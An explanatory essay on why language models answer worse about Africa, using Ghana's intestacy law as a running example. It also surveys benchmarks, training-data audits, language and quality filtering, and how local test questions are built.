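# Western bias in what language models know about African law, health, farming and culture

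## What the knowledge gap is

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are trained on text that is mostly about North America and Europe, and they tend to do worse on questions about African countries. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, the same 100 questions about population and health statistics for each of Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the models averaged about 50 per cent on the British and American versions and 20 per cent on the Nigerian one. Nigeria publishes the figures that the models failed to give.

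Language models give several kinds of wrong answers about Africa, and users can spot some kinds far more easily than others.

### One question and three wrong answers

A man dies in Ghana without leaving a will. His wife, his adult child and his mother survive him. His wife and child first take the property that the law reserves for them, such as a house. How does the law divide the rest of his estate?

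Under section 5 of the *Ghana Intestate Succession Law 1985*, the wife takes three-sixteenths, the child nine-sixteenths and the mother one-eighth. The last eighth follows customary law, the unwritten rules of the community concerned. The child in the question has to be an adult, because a minor still in education is due reasonable provision before anyone divides the rest. The Law is still current. FAOLEX, the legal database of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, lists it as not repealed in its record *Intestate Succession Law, 1985 (PNDCL 111)*, and The Law Platform's *Why we must amend the 40-year old Intestate Succession Act, 1985* argued for changes to it in January 2026.

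A model might have no correct answer. It might respond that it has none, or it might answer that the wife gets half and the others a quarter each, fractions with no basis in the statute. The invented split is a *hallucination*, a confident statement that is false or has no source.

Or the model might divide everything between the widow and the child, as English law would, with nothing for the mother and no customary share. That is a *Western default*, an answer that applies a European or North American rule, treatment or custom where a local one holds. This mistake is unusually easy to make about Ghana because English statutes on intestacy applied there until the 1985 Law ended their effect, according to FAOLEX. Some older text about Ghana therefore supports the wrong answer.

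The last possibility is an answer such as "in African tradition, the extended family decides". This is a *Pan-African generalisation*, which replaces a specific people's or country's practice with a vague continental one. Ghana has a statute that sets fractional shares, and the customs it leaves room for differ between the country's matrilineal and patrilineal communities. The answer omits all of this, though it sounds respectful of local custom.

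The Ghanaian question names its country, but many real questions do not, so the model has to work out which country's rules the user needs. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) points out that this inference can go wrong even when the answer is fluent and plausible. One check in the benchmark *WildSEEK* (2026) is whether an answer presents US regulators, dollar amounts or employment law as universal when the user never mentioned the United States. Graders excuse the answer if it prominently warns that the information is American, which seems right because the assumption does much less harm when the user is told about it.

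The names for the two substitutions come from *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), a test about the Igbo people of southern Nigeria. Its 296 multiple-choice questions have 888 wrong options. Of these, 292 are Western defaults, 166 are Pan-African generalisations, 174 replace an Igbo practice with a Yoruba or Hausa one, and the rest are shallow descriptions. So a model can also err by giving a neighbouring people's practice, much as it might answer the Ghanaian question from Nigerian law.

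When the models in that test had to write their own answers, though, the main problem was hallucination, and Western defaults were less common. An Igbo linguist judged 93 per cent of the English answers to be primarily hallucinations and 4 per cent to be correct. The sample was small, with 59 questions and one grader. The strongest of the eight models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was well behind those of late 2026, so newer models may fail in different proportions.

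### How text becomes stored knowledge

A model gets most of its facts from *pre-training*, the first and longest stage of training. Software splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model processes a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This repeats across trillions of tokens. Facts enter the model through these adjustments, without anyone entering them directly. If thousands of documents mention that Accra is the capital of Ghana, thousands of small adjustments add up until the model completes "The capital of Ghana is" correctly. *Stored knowledge* is whatever a model can answer from its training alone, without searching or receiving documents.

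A fact that appears in only three documents has little effect on a model during training. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rare facts, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain that a fact's average effect on the model is proportional to how often the fact occurs, and that later updates from more common material can overwrite it. They also explain that a model can often reduce its prediction error by guessing something generic. For example, a person born in eighteenth-century France was probably a peasant. Similarly, text about dying without a will probably continues with English or American rules. Guessing those rules would be enough to produce a Western default, even if the model had no preference for the West.

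Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* that the language model OLMo-7B was more likely to answer correctly about facts that appeared more often in its training data. Because that data is public, they could count the documents that contained both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", for 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The logarithm of that count correlated with the chance of a correct answer at r = 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

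Frequent facts might also be easier for some other reason, so an experiment that controls frequency is useful. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts, such as a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles, and added paraphrases of them to the training text at controlled rates. Models scored around chance on facts that were absent from their training text. Accuracy rose with exposure, steeply at first and then more slowly. Learning also transferred little between languages. When a small English–Arabic model was tested in one language, exposure to a fact in the other language counted for about 1 per cent as much as exposure in the language of the question. In a larger model, the figure was about 6 per cent.

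Why do models invent an answer instead of leaving a blank? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a lower bound. They compare writing a true statement with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is true, and show that, roughly,

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging.

A stranger's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern tells them apart, so a model that has not memorised the date cannot reliably recognise the right answer or produce it. After pre-training, a model should therefore hallucinate on at least the share of such facts that appear only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Ghana's three-sixteenths is a lot like a birthday, because no general principle of inheritance would lead anyone to it.

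After pre-training, developers tune the model on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. This teaches it to follow instructions and answer in a helpful form, but it is a poor way to add facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) summarises earlier experiments showing that models learn new facts slowly at this stage, and that learning them may make models hallucinate more about things they had right before. Tuning also changes what a model does when it has no answer. Badhe and colleagues describe tuned models that hedge or decline on obscure topics, while Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests encourage models to guess, because a guess can earn a point and "I don't know" never does.

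A model can learn a fact and still fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, first by giving them the text that led up to each fact, and then by asking about the fact without that text. With the original context, Gemini-3-Pro supplied 94.5 per cent of facts from the least-visited pages. When asked plain questions about the facts it had supplied, with no time to reason first, it answered 63.3 per cent correctly, against 84.6 per cent for the most-visited pages. Letting models reason before answering recovered a good part of the loss. Some apparent ignorance about Africa may therefore be poor recall. It is hard to tell how much, because even an obscure Wikipedia page is prominent compared with a Ghanaian statute or a district planting calendar.

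The knowledge gap doesn't affect how well a model writes. Grammar and tone recur in nearly every document, so a model learns them even if it never saw the fact in question. In the Igbo test, the linguist gave GPT-4o mini an average of 2 out of 2 for language and 0.06 out of 2 for accuracy. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside Africa. Three models named the right article of the European Union's data protection law 94 to 100 per cent of the time, but did so only 6.5 to 40 per cent of the time for the Saudi equivalent. For the Saudi law, they mostly cited specific but wrong articles with the same confidence.

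### How a test works

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions and a fixed scoring method, used to test different models in the same way. Each question has a *reference answer*, which graders treat as correct. For the Ghanaian question, it is the four fractions. Afolabi and colleagues took their reference answers from official sources such as Nigeria's Demographic and Health Survey.

In an *open question*, the model writes its own answer. In a *multiple-choice question*, it selects from a list of options, and the wrong options are called *distractors*. Multiple choice is easy to grade, but a model can score points by guessing. With four options, the *guessing rate* is 25 per cent. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. An expected score of 40 per cent therefore means that the model can answer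 20 per cent of the questions without guessing.

That sum assumes blind guessing, and weak distractors make guessing much easier. One question in the Igbo test concerns a proverb about sharing resources first through the extended family and then through the nuclear family. In the Western default option, resources are "strictly divided into equal individual portions" in the name of "absolute egalitarianism". A careful test-taker could rule that out without knowing any Igbo proverbs. This may be part of why even LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, chose correctly 96.3 per cent of the time in English. On the 59 questions that models also answered in open-ended form, across English and Igbo prompts, GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87 per cent of the time and wrote a fully correct explanation 2.3 per cent of the time. Guessing doesn't account for the whole difference, because explaining a custom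 is harder than recognising it, but anyone who saw only the multiple-choice score would still badly misjudge the model.

Open-ended answers need a grader, and since people are slow and expensive, researchers often use a *model judge*, a language model that grades other models' answers. How reliable it is depends on the task. Afolabi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 compare short answers with a reference, accepting 89 per cent for 88.9 and rejecting different figures. This takes little judgement, though they did not check its grades against those of human graders. Uzor and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score explanations of Igbo custom, and it gave them an average of 0.57 out of 2 for accuracy, while a linguist gave them 0.05. Gemini and the linguist agreed closely on the quality of the language. A judge that lacks the same knowledge as the models it grades will tend to give higher scores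 to answers that sound right.

Scoring rules can also hide differences between kinds of failure. The *NaijaFacts* judge marks a refusal and an invented statistic as equally incorrect, although the invented statistic could mislead someone planning a clinic.

### Law, medicine, farming and custom

Language models make different kinds of errors in the four fields because the facts vary in different ways. Law differs between countries, sometimes completely, so a rule that is valid in Accra can be void in Lomé. Medicine relies on the same biology everywhere, but treatment protocols depend on which diseases are common locally and which drugs and tests a clinic can get. A fever calls for different first steps in a malarial district than in Oslo. Farming advice varies even within a country, with the soil and the start of the rains, so a national answer may be wrong for half the country.

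When a language model doesn't know a custom, the reason is often that nobody wrote it down. Uzor and colleagues describe Igbo knowledge as held in oral traditions, and they wrote their questions with native speakers instead of collecting them from the web. A model that learns from text can learn such knowledge only second-hand, from people who wrote about it.

### What "Western" and "African" leave out

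An average over Africa's 54 countries does not describe any one of them well. When Afolabi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 in English on all 54, it scored from 28.8 per cent on Chad to 58.4 per cent on Morocco. With about 120 questions per country, each score is uncertain by roughly nine points either way. The difference between the highest and lowest scores is real, but the ranking of countries in the middle is mostly unreliable.

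In the 54-country test, the type of fact affected accuracy more than the country did. Claude Opus 5 got 96 per cent of the culture questions right, 98 per cent of the politics questions and 26 per cent of the statistics questions. The culture score does not contradict the Igbo results, because the culture questions covered well-known facts such as landmarks, while the Igbo test included a question about what it means when a kola nut breaks into five pieces. Countries also contain many peoples, so a statement that is true of one Nigerian community can be false of another.

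The term "Western" is just as loose, because models' knowledge is strongest on the well-documented parts of the West rather than all of it. Afolabi and colleagues cite a test on American counties in which models scored 56.8 per cent on narrative questions and under 15.5 per cent on numerical ones, so models struggle with local statistics even for the United States. On comparable national facts, models scored higher on the British and American sets than on any African country's. Models can also do badly for minorities within Western countries. Badhe and colleagues point to work in which models failed reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English that they solved in standard English.

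### Missing facts and Western values

Much research on "Western bias" studies which values a model leans towards rather than what it knows. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, define the bias as a tendency to fall back on Western values, norms and practices. They ask open-ended questions about everyday life and count an answer as a success if it favours no culture.

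The Ghanaian question is one of fact, and a culturally neutral answer to it is wrong because the right answer is specific to Ghana. Whether a widow *ought* to receive more than three-sixteenths is a question of value on which Ghanaians disagree, and no reference answer can settle it. But questions about people's customs and values can also be factual. A model can be wrong, for example, about what Igbo tradition counts as a good death.

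Missing knowledge can also distort a description without making any sentence false. Tan and colleagues cite a study in which models attached the word "traditional" to non-Western cultures far more often than to Western ones. A model that knows little about how people in Kumasi eat or marry today can still write a page about tradition, possibly without any factual errors.

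## Finding the gap in the training data

Models learn facts best when those facts recur in their pre-training data, so an auditor can look for gaps in the data before testing a model. The auditor estimates how much text deals with Africa, and how much of that deals with law, medicine, farming or custom. The auditor uses these estimates to predict where a model will fail, then has to test the model to confirm the prediction.

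Developers of the leading chatbots keep their training data private, so auditors mostly study public collections. Many of these come from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies billions of web pages a month and offers the copies for free. Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus*, put its archive at about 250 billion pages and warned that it is not a representative sample of the web. An audit of a public collection applies to a private model only to the extent that the developer trained the model on similar text.

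### Four counts of the same text

An auditor can count documents by language, country of publication, country described and field. Each count misses something, as these invented examples show.

| Document | Language | Published in | Describes | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana's intestacy law on a Ghanaian government site | English | Ghana | Ghana | Law |
| A London newspaper's report on inheritance in Kumasi | English | United Kingdom | Ghana | Law |
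| An encyclopedia article about a French village | Egyptian Arabic | Unclear | France | Geography |
| A Cairo engineer's article on solar cells | English | Netherlands | No country | Engineering |

An auditor needs to label each document by language, place of publication, country described and field, because no single label is enough. Counting documents in African languages includes only the article about the French village, which would teach a model nothing about Africa. Counting by place of publication includes the statute but leaves out the London report. Counting by country described includes both texts about Ghana, but would also include a hotel page that mentions Accra once. Counting by field excludes the hotel page, but on its own doesn't separate Ghanaian law from English law.

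*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that over half of the documents in large collections such as RedPajama have at least one duplicate. It therefore makes sense to count documents both with and without copies. The total with copies is closer to what a model is trained on, while the total without them shows how many separate sources there are.

Nobody can read billions of pages, so auditors take a sample. Ilyankou and colleagues chose their sample size with a standard formula from survey research:

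n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here p is the share of documents expected to have some property, e is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. They had no good guess at p, so they used 0.5, which gives the largest sample. With a margin of half a percentage point, the formula gives 38,416 documents. They drew slightly more than that from each of three Common Crawl releases, used Gemini 1.5 Flash to search them for street addresses and map coordinates, and reviewed all its responses by hand. About 18.7 per cent of documents contained an address or coordinates.

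This works only for common properties. If one document in 10,000 concerned Malawi, a sample of 38,416 would include about four, too few to divide by field. For a small country, it's better to search the whole collection for local place names, then sample the matches to see how many are about the country and what they cover.

### African languages on the web

The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent counts by language. It gives Wikipedia figures for June 2025, when 53 of the 341 active language editions were in African languages. Together, those 53 editions held less than 5 per cent of more than 65 million articles, while the German edition alone held 4.6 per cent.

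Even that small share is inflated, because nearly two-thirds of the articles are in one edition, the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia. In December 2026 it had about 1.63 million articles, and the other 60 or so African-language editions had about 880,000 between them. Without Egyptian Arabic, the African share of Wikipedia would fall from a little under 4 per cent to a little over 1 per cent.

Much of the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia is also very thin. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) describes how a few users filled it by running English articles through simple templates and Google Translate without checking the results. By March 2024, one account had created 88.57 per cent of the articles, and about 46 per cent of all articles had fewer than 50 words. It is unclear how many came from templates, because the paper gives both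 "more than one million", which would be over 60 per cent, and 42.72 per cent. On a standard measure of vocabulary range, the tiny Moroccan Arabic edition scored nearly twice as high as the Egyptian one. Training on the Egyptian edition would give a model a lot of Egyptian Arabic text but, for the edition's size, little information about Egypt.

Egyptians mostly read Wikipedia in standard Arabic. In December 2022 they viewed that edition about 43 million times and the Egyptian Arabic edition 2 million times. Standard Arabic is also used in many countries outside Africa, but a count of African languages that excludes it misses much of what Egyptians read and write.

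The report also covers FineWeb2, a public collection of web text in languages other than English. African languages make up less than 0.5 per cent of its more than 4 billion documents, compared with 13.3 per cent for Russian and 7 per cent for French. Azime and colleagues caution that their results depend heavily on the software that identifies each document's language.

The 0.5 per cent is the share of the collection written in African languages, not the share that comes from Africa. Adding English would shrink the African-language share further but would also bring in Ghana's statutes, Kenyan court judgments and Nigerian newspapers. The French documents include pages from Dakar and Abidjan as well as Paris, and a language count can't separate them. The figure is most useful for predicting how well a model will handle Hausa or Amharic. To predict what the model knows about northern Nigeria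 or Ethiopia, an auditor has to count documents by place rather than by language.

### Places of publication and places described

The simplest clue to where a page comes from is its web address, such as .gh for Ghana, but most sites use an ending like .com that belongs to no country. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied 10.3 million English-language websites from Common Crawl, and only 10.38 per cent had a national web address. Their software found a country for 63.2 per cent by picking out place names on each site's "About" page and using the context to decide, for example, whether "Alexandria" meant the city in Egypt or the one in Virginia. In a hand check of 200 pages, about 79 per cent of sites with a detected country came from the country they mentioned most. Most sites were American or British, and South Africa was the only African country among the ten most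 common.

It is harder to tell which country a text describes. *AtlasNLP* (2026) catalogues the datasets that language researchers build and use. It lists the makers' country for 98.2 per cent of its records, but only 18.2 per cent explicitly label the country the data represents. Of 197 countries, 121 have ten records or fewer and 39 have none. A missing label doesn't prove that the content is missing, and the catalogue covers research datasets rather than pre-training text. A dataset's language is a poor guide to the country it represents, because a dataset labelled "English" could represent almost any country.

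Searching for place names gets closer to finding the gap. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) counted the countries named in image collections, using captions that mention everyday things such as houses, roads and flags. English captions over-represented the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and under-represented African and South American countries. In Japanese captions, Japan appeared most often. Text in African languages seems to favour local places in the same way. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) examined the names in one African-language dataset and found that over half were African, though the United States, the United Kingdom and France were still among the ten most-mentioned countries.

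The same skew appears in collections of English text. The English part of C4, an older collection drawn from Common Crawl, is heavy with Wikipedia articles, patents and American news, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, cite mapping studies in which Wikipedia articles about identifiable places clustered in North America and Western Europe, with much of Africa sparsely covered. None of these sources gives the share of pre-training text about Ghana or any other African country, which is the number an auditor would most want.

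### Fields within African scholarship

The largest breakdown by field comes from *Africa-Papers* (Owusu, 2026), which assembled 844,807 academic papers, containing 10.15 billion tokens, as training text for models. Medicine and public health account for 198,240 papers, or 23.5 per cent, and agriculture and food security for 152,027, or 18 per cent. The humanities, which include African linguistics and history, have 48,471. Law and governance have 2,595, about 0.3 per cent of the total, or one for every 76 in medicine and public health.

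This suggests that scholarship contains few explanations of African law for a model to learn from. It doesn't show that models have learned 76 times as much about African medicine as about African law, because most law appears in statutes and judgments, which a collection of academic papers doesn't include. An article that explains what section 5 of Ghana's intestacy law means for a widow is useful training data because it repeats the rule in ordinary language next to the question that people ask.

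"African" also has a loose meaning in this collection. About 168,000 of the papers come from African journals, an agricultural repository called CGSpace, and the preprint server arXiv. The other 677,000 or so, roughly 80 per cent, were included because an author worked at an African institution, so the Cairo engineer's article on solar cells would qualify. The number of papers *about* Africa must be smaller than the total, though Owusu does not estimate it.

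Owusu states that African scholarship makes up less than 0.5 per cent of existing training data, but describes no measurement behind the figure. One passage gives it as a share of all pre-training tokens, and another as a share of only the academic part, which is far smaller. Both claims could easily be true, but neither is evidence. The similar figure for FineWeb2 is unrelated, because it concerns languages. The paper also outlines tests of whether training on the collection improves models, but reports no results.

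*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* lists Nemotron-CC, a general collection, at 7 trillion tokens. All of Africa-Papers would be about 0.15 per cent of that.

### How text drops out before training

Some knowledge, such as a land register kept in a district office, never becomes text on the web, so models don't learn it. Badhe and colleagues note that models do worse on history that people seldom discuss online, and that this most affects regions whose records were digitised late or unevenly.

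Language policy also limits what people write down, and in which language, as *Where Are We?* (Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, 2025) explains. In Nigeria, English is the official language and only three of 512 Indigenous languages have regional recognition. Ghana recognises ten of its 73 for institutional use. Governments and major newspapers therefore publish mainly in English, French or Portuguese. Recognition can also be symbolic. Kiswahili is an official language of the African Union, but the Union's website and documents are in English and French. Indigenous languages are more common on radio and television, but broadcasts leave no written record unless someone transcribes them.

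Adebara and colleagues connect these policies to data through *Sahara*, a benchmark they built from 30 public datasets. It covers 517 African languages, but for most of them the only task is to identify which language a text is in. Translation covers 29 languages, and general-knowledge questions cover 16. Adebara and colleagues conclude that policy affects how much data is available, and through that how well models perform. The mechanism is plausible, since a state that publishes in a language creates text in it. But recognised languages also tend to have more speakers, schools and newspapers, so comparing languages can't isolate the effect of policy.

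Much knowledge of custom therefore stays unwritten. Legal texts exist, but in English or French, so an auditor who counts only texts in African languages will overlook them.

Published text can still be lost in a PDF, the usual format for reports, gazettes and academic papers. Owusu explains that older extraction software reads straight across a two-column page, joining lines from separate columns into nonsense. The Africa-Papers software keeps the columns apart, marks headings and tries to preserve tables, which contain many of a country's statistics. It also rejects any file that yields 150 characters or fewer. A scanned page is a picture and contains no characters until software recognises the letters, a step that Owusu does not describe. The software would therefore probably reject an old government gazette that was scanned and posted online.

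The next loss comes from *language identification*. To collect English text, developers use software to estimate how likely each page is to be English, then discard pages that score below a cutoff. Lucy and colleagues list cutoffs of 0.5 for the data behind Meta's first LLaMA model and 0.99 for C4. The two datasets used different programs, but suppose both programs gave a score of 0.8 to a Ghanaian forum page written half in English and half in Twi. The LLaMA data would include the page, but C4 would not. Lucy and colleagues found that such software can remove English text from countries where English is not the main language, because it assumes that each page is in only one language. Their sample included only pages that had passed a cutoff of 0.5, so the full loss is probably larger than they could observe.

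Identifying African languages is harder still. In Adebara and colleagues' test, GPT-4o named the correct language for only about 21 per cent of a sample drawn from the 517. Developers use specialised software for this job rather than chatbots, but errors would still cause text to be mislabelled or discarded. *FineWeb2* (2025), the paper behind the collection, warns that even when text is correctly labelled, a single fixed set of rules risks filtering some languages inappropriately. Its software therefore adjusts the rules to each language's statistics.

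Finally, developers apply *quality filters*. One type is a small program trained to distinguish approved text, such as Wikipedia and books, from ordinary web pages. It scores each new page by how closely it resembles the approved text. The score reflects a page's style and subject but not its accuracy, so a precise account of yam storage on a farmers' forum could score lower than a vague encyclopedia entry.

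*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested a copy of the filter used for GPT-3 on American high school newspapers, matching each school to its ZIP code. The researchers expected newspapers from wealthier areas to score higher because they are closer to the formal writing the filter favours. Lucy and colleagues cite this work as evidence that quality filters can disfavour text by minoritised groups. The newspaper study covers only the United States, so it supports this mechanism but gives no estimate for Africa.

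*AboutMe* does include African websites. Lucy and colleagues applied ten filters to its pages, including the rules DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model. These rules remove pages that are too short, repetitive or full of symbols, or that lack common English words. They removed 29 per cent of pages from North African sites and 26 per cent from North American ones. Subject mattered far more than region. The rules removed 19 per cent of pages from legal sites and 47 per cent from women's fashion sites, apparently because shop pages are mostly product names.

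A difference of three percentage points is too small to explain the knowledge gap. If five successive filters each kept 71 per cent of North African pages and 74 per cent of North American ones, North Africa would lose about a fifth of its share relative to North America. That loss would be worth correcting, but African sites are a small minority of the web before any filter runs. No sub-Saharan region was among the five most or five least filtered by these rules. On this evidence, most of the scarcity comes from what people publish online and in which formats, and filtering adds to it.

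### From scarce text to a wrong answer

Scarcity matters because models answer more accurately about facts that more documents mention, as the study of OLMo-7B showed. Earlier researchers, including Kandpal and colleagues in 2023, often attributed models' failure to recall rare facts to not having memorised them.

Calderon and colleagues found that models had often stored a rare fact but failed to recall it, which complicates this account. Their method is useful to an auditor who has no access to the training data. They give the model the passage that leads up to a fact and have it either continue the passage or answer a question placed at the end. They count the fact as stored if the model gets more than half of its gradable answers right on either task. They count it as known if the model gets more than half right on each of four plain questions, asked without the passage. Two of these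 questions reverse the direction of the fact. For Ghana, an auditor would ask both what share a widow receives and which relative receives three-sixteenths.

By this measure, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent without reasoning first. With reasoning, models recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

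A fact the model never stored calls for more training text or a larger model, while one it stored but can't recall may need only better tuning or more time to reason. An auditor could apply the same test to African documents by giving a model the opening of section 5 of Ghana's intestacy law and stopping just before the first fraction. That fraction, three-sixteenths, is hard to guess, so a correct completion would be good evidence that the model had stored it. A wrong completion would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, since the model might still recall the fact from a different prompt.

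Frequency is only one influence. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) considers both pre-training data and features of language as sources of cultural bias. One such language feature may be how models split words. Badhe and colleagues explain that the splitting software keeps common English words whole but breaks rare names and words from less documented languages into many fragments, which makes them harder to learn.

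The effect of scarcity also depends on whether a question names its country. A toy model makes this easier to see. It treats a language model as if it first guessed which country the user meant, and then answered for that country:

p(answer) = sum over countries of p(country | prompt) × p(answer | country)

The term p(country | prompt) is the probability of each country given the wording of the question, and p(answer | country) is the probability of an answer given a particular country. Separating the two is a way to reason about a model's answers, though the model may not perform these steps internally.

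Suppose someone asks a model how to divide a man's estate between his widow, adult child and mother, and doesn't mention Ghana. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the model gives a 95 per cent probability that the question is about a Western country, 2 per cent that it is about Ghana and 3 per cent that it is about the rest of the world. It gives a Western rule 90 per cent of the time for a Western country and 30 per cent of the time for the rest of the world. It gives Ghana's fractions only for Ghana.

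When the country is identified as Ghana, a model that learned Ghana's law well gives the correct fractions 70 per cent of the time and a Western rule 20 per cent of the time. For a model that barely learned it, the figures are 5 and 60 per cent. If the question doesn't name Ghana, the first model's chance of giving a correct answer is only 0.02 × 0.70, or 1.4 per cent, and its chance of giving a Western rule is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.03 × 0.30, or 86.8 per cent.

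| What the model learned about Ghana's law | Question names Ghana | Correct fractions | Western rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | No | 1.4% | 86.8% |
| A lot | Yes | 70% | 20% |
| Very little | No | 0.1% | 87.6% |
| Very little | Yes | 5% | 60% |

When the country isn't named, the two models are almost impossible to tell apart, because both produce a Western default even though one of them has the right answer available. In practice the pattern would be even stronger. A model that always gives its most probable answer would choose the Western rule every time, and Badhe and colleagues point out that common settings for generating text discard improbable words.

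Naming Ghana in the question solves the problem for the model that learned Ghanaian law. The other model improves from 0.1 to 5 per cent but still gives a Western rule most of the time, because it learned little else. So a test should include each question with and without the country's name. A large improvement means the model had learned the relevant information but defaulted to the wrong country. That default may be reasonable if most people who ask such questions live in the West.

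The toy model also shows that an auditor should count text about Ghanaian inheritance separately from other text about Ghana. Any writing about Ghana can help a model recognise the country from clues such as "Kumasi" or "cedis", which raises p(country | prompt), but only writing that covers Ghanaian inheritance can raise p(answer | country). If a country has plenty of news and travel writing online but hardly any writing about its law, a model could therefore identify the user's country correctly and still divide the estate by English rules.

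## Writing questions that test knowledge of Africa

Researchers can audit training data to predict where a model will fail, then test the model to check the prediction. They can build the test by translating an existing one, adapting it to another country, or having local people write a new one.

An exam question about how English law divides an estate between a widow and her child would still be about English law if it were translated into Twi, a Ghanaian language. Someone adapting the question could change "English" to "Ghanaian" and take a new reference answer from section 5 of Ghana's intestacy law. A Ghanaian lawyer writing questions from scratch might ask who receives the customary eighth in a matrilineal family. Editing the English exam would not produce that question, because English law has no customary share.

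| Method | What a high score shows | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | The model can use its existing knowledge in another language | Translators and reviewers for every language | The questions are about somewhere else |
| Adapt | The model knows the local answers to questions first written elsewhere | Local experts to replace answers and reject questions | Some questions make no sense locally |
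| Write locally | The model knows what local people thought worth asking | Local authors, sources and several reviewers | Scores are hard to compare between countries |

Translation is fairly cheap. For *IrokoBench*, a test in 17 African languages, Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) paid $549.78 to translate 1,020 pairs of sentences in South Africa and $355.86 in Nigeria, or about 54 and 35 cents a pair. Collecting local knowledge takes much more labour. For *BLEnD*, a test about everyday life, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) sought five people's answers to each of 500 questions in each of 16 countries and regions, or about 40,000 answers before checking.

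### What a translated exam contains

Many tests in African languages are translations of MMLU (*Massive Multitask Language Understanding*), a collection of English multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. American students gathered the questions from free online sources. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) examined how much of MMLU depends on knowing a particular place or culture.

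Singh and colleagues took 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and had 200 annotators label those that required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English to answer correctly. At least three annotators reviewed each question, and a label counted if at least half of them applied it. The 792 questions with any of the three labels, or 28 per cent, were called *culturally sensitive*, including one about voting behaviour in the United States.

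The paper's introduction describes the whole 28 per cent as requiring Western-centric knowledge. That is slightly too high, because a question about India also counts as culturally sensitive. Western culture accounted for 86.5 per cent of the culture labels, while North America accounted for 64.5 per cent of the region labels and Europe for 20.4 per cent. Based on these figures, between 23 and 27 per cent of the full sample depended on knowledge of the West, allowing for questions with both labels. Very few questions concerned Africa, and two-thirds of the African region labels were for Egypt or South Africa.

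The labels may also miss some local content. Annotators marked only 19 of the 350 medical questions as culturally sensitive, and none in the Clinical Knowledge subject. Someone who has only lived under one set of medical guidelines may assume that a question about the first treatment for a fever has the same answer everywhere.

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on the full sample and on each part of it. The rankings moved by an average of 7.3 places per language on the culturally sensitive questions, compared with 3.7 on the remaining questions. These figures must be totals across all 14 models, since no model moved more than three places in any of the human-translated languages. On average, then, each model moved about half a place on the culturally sensitive questions. Some of the changes would still matter to a buyer. In Swahili, for example, Claude Sonnet 3.5 overtook GPT-4o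 on these questions.

A higher score on this subset mostly shows that a model knows more about the United States, because *Global MMLU* labels and translates the original MMLU questions without adding local ones. It isn't evidence that the model knows more about Africa. The subset is mainly useful for separating general academic knowledge from knowledge of the West, since a single MMLU score combines the two.

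### Gaps between English and African languages

To avoid the Western content of MMLU, Adelani and colleagues built AfriMMLU, the part of *IrokoBench* that tests knowledge, from five subjects that they considered "culturally unbiased (or international)" and simpler to translate. Professional translators translated 500 test questions, 100 per subject. With the best of five prompt wordings, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 87.4 per cent in English and averaged 60.0 per cent across 16 African languages, ranging from 77.4 in Swahili to 33.6 in Ewe. Over all five wordings, its average across the African languages was 54.8 per cent.

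The scores by subject show what kind of gap this is.

| Subject | English | African average | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 88 | 75.1 | 61 |
| International law | 90 | 66.9 | 38 |
| High school geography | 93 | 55.6 | 27 |
| High school microeconomics | 98 | 54.3 | 19 |
| Global facts | 67 | 48.0 | 36 |

GPT-4o got 98 per cent of the microeconomics questions right in English. Its score fell by 44 points on average when the same questions were in African languages. Awkward translations may account for some of the loss, but ignorance of Africa can't, since the questions were about microeconomics.

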